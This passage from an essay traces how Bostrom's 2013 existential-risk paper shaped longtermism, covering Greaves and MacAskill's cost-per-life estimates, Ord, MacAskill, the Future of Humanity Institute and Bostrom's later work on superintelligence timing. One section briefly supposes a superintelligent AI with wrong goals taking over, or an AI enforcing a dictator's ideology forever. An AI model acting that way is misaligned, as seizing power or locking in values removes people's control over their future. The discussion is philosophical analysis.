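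Counting deaths also leaves out the harm of a permanent tyranny that kills nobody. A government that judged the freedom tags only by the lives they saved would miss the main argument against them, which is that they could help create such a tyranny.

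## How did the argument shape longtermism, and where do the two differ?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Will MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017, more than four years after Bostrom's paper came out. Until then, people who held this view usually said they were interested in reducing existential risk. Toby Ord, who was writing *The Precipice* at the time, had begun discussing a better name with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

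MacAskill wanted a new term partly because "existential risk" was jargon, and people who heard it tended to think only of extinction. It also didn't fit everyone in the group. Someone might work on existential risk purely for the sake of people alive today, if they thought the danger this century was high and easy to reduce. Someone else might care a great deal about the distant future but prefer to improve its values or political institutions.

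William MacAskill's original definition of longtermism was more demanding, making long-run effects the most important determinant of the value of our actions. By 2019 he was calling that claim "strong longtermism" and using "longtermism" for a milder view, because he expected most people to accept the long-term future as one important priority but not as the most important. He pointed out that environmentalists don't claim that protecting the environment always comes first.

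### What later writers took from the 2013 paper

Greaves and MacAskill first set out the academic argument for longtermism in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* in September 2019. They quoted Bostrom's main results at length, but only to support the claim that extinction would be astronomically bad on the total view. They named "Astronomical Waste" and Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis as precedents for their whole argument. In their revised version, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) replaced the quotation with a calculation using their own numbers and cited the same page of Bostrom's paper for the general point. A third version appeared in 2025 as a chapter of an Oxford University Press book.

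Other philosophers have used the paper in different ways. The 2019 version of Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* lists Bostrom among the proponents of longtermism. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, cites him for the claim that preventing extinction is especially valuable, which it distinguishes from longtermism. Stefan Riedener's *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* uses only the definition of existential risk, and Thorstad quotes the calculation to criticise it.

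The 2013 paper gave longtermists a definition of existential risk and a memorable calculation. The broader thesis, that the far future should dominate our most important decisions, comes at least as much from Bostrom's earlier paper and from Beckstead.

### Lives per hundred dollars

Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism by two claims about the most important decisions people face today: every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They suggest counting everything more than about a century from now as the far future. In 2019 they had made a similar claim about "a wide class" of decisions. The later version is narrower, covering choices such as how a society or a donor spends money that could go to any cause, or which career a graduate chooses.

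To defend it, they compare the largest benefits available. Suppose the most good we can do in the near future is 1 unit, and we can do 10 units of good in the far future without harming anyone in the near future. Any option within 10% of the best must then be worth at least 9 units. At most 1 of those can come from the near future, so at least 8 come from the far future.

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill use malaria bed nets as their benchmark for helping people in the near future. Bed nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, they use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they think any reasonable estimate would be at least this high. On Newberry's figures, even a one in a trillion chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would be enough to reach it. Their low estimate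 is 10¹⁸. Their "restricted" estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years and that no digital minds ever exist.

These are the expected gains in lives for each $100 spent:

| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's past search for large asteroids | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
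| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The asteroid search is the best documented. NASA had spent $71 million on it by 2012, and had found all the asteroids at least 10 kilometres across in 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the impact of such an asteroid would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that with warning we could reduce that chance by a twentieth. Their result also implies a chance of impact of about one in 1.4 million. Multiplying these gives a total reduction in risk of about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100. On the low estimate, that is 20 cents per life. (Thorstad reports their figure as 14 cents.)

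The search found nearly all the dangerous asteroids, so that bargain is no longer available. The chance that one of the remaining asteroids will hit Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million, and finding them could cost another $1.2 billion. That would still do more good than bed nets on the two larger estimates, but only about a thousandth as much on the smallest.

For someone who expects only 10¹⁴ future lives, the case depends on AI, and the AI figures are the least certain in the table. Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard quantitative evidence for these figures. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and judge that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. By those figures, the spending would save 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as bed nets, which leaves a lot of room for error. But if both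 percentages were 0.001%, $100 would save only 0.001 lives. They call that combination unreasonable, though they accept that others may disagree.

The estimate also reflects conditions in 2021. Greaves and MacAskill wrote then that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a focus on these dangers, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on them. Companies and governments now employ far more people on AI safety, so an extra billion dollars would probably achieve less. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument depends on this kind of neglect. They aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

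Their population estimates are much smaller than Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, and their smallest is a hundredth of his Earth-bound figure. Smaller estimates make the argument easier to accept, but they also leave it open to ordinary disputes about cost, such as whether finding an asteroid costs $71 million or $1.2 billion, which would not matter with 10⁵² lives at stake.

### From what is best to what we ought to do

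Bostrom offered maxipok only to people who were already acting out of impersonal concern. Greaves and MacAskill argue for a duty, and they want the argument to convince people who reject consequentialism:

1. When a great deal is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is fairly small, we ought to choose one of the best options.
2. The most important decisions facing people today meet these conditions.
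3. So in those decisions we ought to choose one of the best options, which, if strong longtermism is true, will be one of the best for the far future.

The opening premise is plausible in emergencies such as wartime, when most people think they have to give up luxuries and perhaps accept some danger. One objection is that tiny benefits to vast numbers of people can't add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could improve any other person's prospects only very slightly, but might still be obliged to fight. They concede in a note that this isn't quite the same as passing up a chance to save many identifiable people. That is a large concession, because a government that moves money from hospitals to asteroid detection may be passing up such a chance.

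They also say more than Bostrom did about the limits on what may be done for the sake of the long term. Even if the French Revolution made the world more democratic in the long run, they don't think this would justify the guillotine. Prohibitions on atrocities may be absolute or nearly so, and there is almost always another way to achieve about as much long-term good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. The prohibition matters more than the point about alternatives, because a government convinced that it has no alternative won't be restrained by the general observation that there usually is one.

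### Does longtermism need the total view?

Bostrom assumed a simple version of the total view for his calculation and gave separate reasons for preventing existential catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill also start from the total view, but they look for ways to help the far future that don't depend on the value of creating happy people.

The main example is AI. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might take over and settle the stars, filling them with other minds. A dictator might hand power to an AI designed to keep his ideology in force forever. In both cases the future contains an enormous population whatever we do now, so the question is how well those beings live. People can care about that even if they see no loss in a happy person never being born, or see no point in preventing extinction because they expect the future to be bad on balance.

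This improves on the 2013 calculation, although it isn't compatible with every person-affecting view. On the narrowest of these views, we can't compare the populations that result if our choices change who is born. Greaves and MacAskill reject such views as implausible for that reason.

Like Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill must assume that wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs. Both arguments also require some idea of what will help. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have missed the importance of science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. We may be making mistakes just as large. They reply that we can include "possibilities I haven't thought of" when we estimate probabilities, and that it's still rational to choose the best option we know of. This answers the charge of irrationality, but the same reply would have applied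 to a medieval longtermist who spread Christianity by force.

Their more practical suggestion is to fund research into what works, or to save the money until someone finds out. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, with part of it locked up for 200 years. By 1990 the funds had grown to nearly $5 million and $2.3 million. Bostrom also recommended research, but saving for centuries makes much less sense for someone who fears that most of the danger will come this century.

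### *The Precipice*

Ord brought the case for preventing existential catastrophe to a wide audience. He defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is shorter than Bostrom's definition but covers the same range of disasters.

Ord (2020), in the chapter *Existential risk*, gives several independent reasons to care. Besides the future we would lose, he appeals to what we owe earlier generations, the virtues a civilisation ought to have, and the possibility that we are the only intelligent life in the universe. Bostrom had made some of these points in 2013, but they are central for Ord. Ord also puts the chance of catastrophe within a century at one in six, so he doesn't need to multiply a minute probability by 10⁵² lives. Even someone who gave future people no weight would want to reduce a risk that large. Yet he judges that the world spends more each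 year on ice cream than on making sure that its technologies don't destroy it.

Ord's immediate goal is "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. To reach it, humanity has to deal with the dangers it already faces and build institutions that keep new ones under control. He then hopes for a "long reflection", perhaps lasting many generations, in which people work out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible.

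Bostrom's goal was to reach technological maturity in good condition. That is compatible with Ord's goal of security, but Ord's order of events is clearer. A civilisation could become secure long before it was mature, and could then take its time. Ord's plan does depend on safety being achievable and lasting, a hypothesis Thorstad disputes.

### *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill once thought that effective altruists, who try to find the best ways of helping others, should concentrate on global poverty. He wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as the case that would have changed his mind ten years earlier. He gives values and institutions as much attention as survival, with one part of the book on changing civilisation's direction and another on extinction, collapse and stagnation.

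He judges a long-term change by its significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is how much better it makes the world while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how far it depended on us rather than happening anyway. Suppose a reform would make civilisation 1% better for a tenth of its future, and there is a 50% chance that someone else would have achieved it. Its expected value is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05% of the value of the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points would do about as much good, provided the future was otherwise secure.

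His main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he argues was not an inevitable result of economic progress. Without particular campaigners, he thinks, slavery might have survived into the industrial age. If he is right, moral views that seem obvious now could easily have been different, and an AI that enforced one generation's views forever might preserve terrible mistakes. But one successful campaign is weak evidence about what lasts for a million years. Abolition has so far lasted a couple of centuries, and it might have come later in another way.

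MacAskill's book and Bostrom's paper are closest on stagnation. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who must keep climbing to reach safety because she will tire and fall if she stays where she is. Bostrom uses a rocket to make the same point. But Bostrom classed permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself, while MacAskill mainly worries that a long pause at a dangerous level of technology would lead to collapse or extinction.

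### Better futures

In August 2025, Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays MacAskill wrote partly with Fin Moorehouse. He separates the chance that we survive from how good the future will be if we do. To illustrate, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilisation will achieve only 10% of what it could. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

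The example measures only the room for improvement. Nobody knows how to turn a mediocre future into an ideal one, whereas people do know how to monitor pathogens. The 10% figure is also a value judgement. Someone with less demanding standards might put it at 90%, and then the gain from improving the future would be less than half the gain from securing it. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe could also include a civilisation permanently wasting nine-tenths of its potential, so he would have reason to prevent that too.

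In *Beyond Existential Risk*, their 2026 case against maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi suggest treaties, limits on computing power, and using AI to help people think about ethics, perhaps by building systems that can produce moral arguments no human has thought of. Such systems would be valuable if people could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Otherwise, the systems could lead everyone to the same mistake.

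### Where longtermists disagree

Longtermists are also divided about economic growth. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Tarsney lists among longtermism's proponents, sees growth as one of the best ways to improve the long run. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill thought that faster progress could be extremely valuable if it gave humanity an extra year at its peak, which they imagined as 10¹⁷ people living lives ten times as good as ours. But if faster progress also brings the end forward by a year, humanity gains no time at the peak and loses a year at the present level. Greaves and MacAskill left the suggestion out in 2021. Bostrom had put safety well ahead of speed in 2003.

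Another dispute is over how many of our choices should depend on their long-term effects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. If there are a few excellent long-term projects that nobody has funded, the next million dollars should go to them. It doesn't follow that long-term effects should decide how we spend the next trillion, or most of our other choices, as the expansive form holds. Greaves and Tarsney don't settle which form is more plausible. Bostrom's claim about the value of "even the tiniest reduction" in existential risk fits the expansive form much better.

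Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, say we should give significant weight to institutions' very long-term effects when we evaluate them. They suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. A constitution can plausibly affect people centuries later, while a single donor usually has only a very small chance of doing so.

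All of these arguments appear in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). Both its editors and its contributors include one of the view's founders and one of its most persistent critics. Bostrom argued for one priority in his 2013 paper, while longtermism has become a field in which people who accept the importance of the far future can disagree about almost everything that follows.

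### The institute and the money

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from its foundation in 2005, and Ord worked there for years. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, the University of Oxford's statement of the research's influence up to 2013, says that Bostrom's work inspired a similar centre in Cambridge. He advised government bodies and companies, including the insurer Amlin, which then gave £900,000 for joint research on systemic risk. In April 2013, two months after the paper appeared, a BBC article based on interviews about existential risk drew 1.2 million readers in a day.

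The institute closed in April 2024 after 19 years. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes the closing statement, in which the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university's philosophy faculty. The faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. By then the institute's ideas no longer depended on it, because researchers elsewhere had taken them up and donors were paying for the work.

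Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, became the largest of these donors. Another, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 with Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an adviser, and committed well over $100 million to longtermist projects within months. Its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November amid a fraud for which its founder later went to prison. The fund's staff then resigned, and many projects lost their promised grants. The collapse damaged longtermism's reputation, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

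### Bostrom's later position

In the closing words of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still called reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". In his 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence, he instead asks what would be best for people who are already alive. He also sets aside digital minds with moral status, which made up the 10⁵² lives in his earlier estimate.

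Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it is built, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, building it increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone at once is below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

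Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. The best delay is often a few years at most. It is short if safety improves very fast, because the danger is soon gone, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest if safety improves at a rate between the two. Discounting future years usually favours waiting longer, since the centuries of extra life then count for less. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

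This can diverge widely from the 2013 argument. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone if we build it now, and a 5% chance if we wait ten years. About 170,000 people die each day, so some 620 million would die during the wait, between 7% and 8% of the world's population. Each person alive today has on average a 90% chance of living to benefit if we build it now and about an 88% chance if we wait, so existing people do slightly better if we hurry. But on the total view, with a billion years ahead, reducing the risk by five percentage points would be worth a delay of 50 million years.

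The example also shows a limit to what Greaves and MacAskill showed. Making AI safer is good on nearly any moral view if nothing else is sacrificed. But if making it safer means delaying it, existing people lose years of life, and whether the delay is worthwhile again depends on whose interests count.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Some other readers wondered whether Bostrom had changed his mind. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse a purely person-affecting stance, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He also denied that a 97% risk would be acceptable, since his simplest model leaves out too much.

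Bostrom's answer is consistent with what he wrote in 2003, that people who care only about existing lives would have to balance safety against speed. He has now analysed the timing of superintelligence in detail from that perspective. He had planned to analyse it from the impersonal perspective as well, but says in his preface that this work "might never get done".
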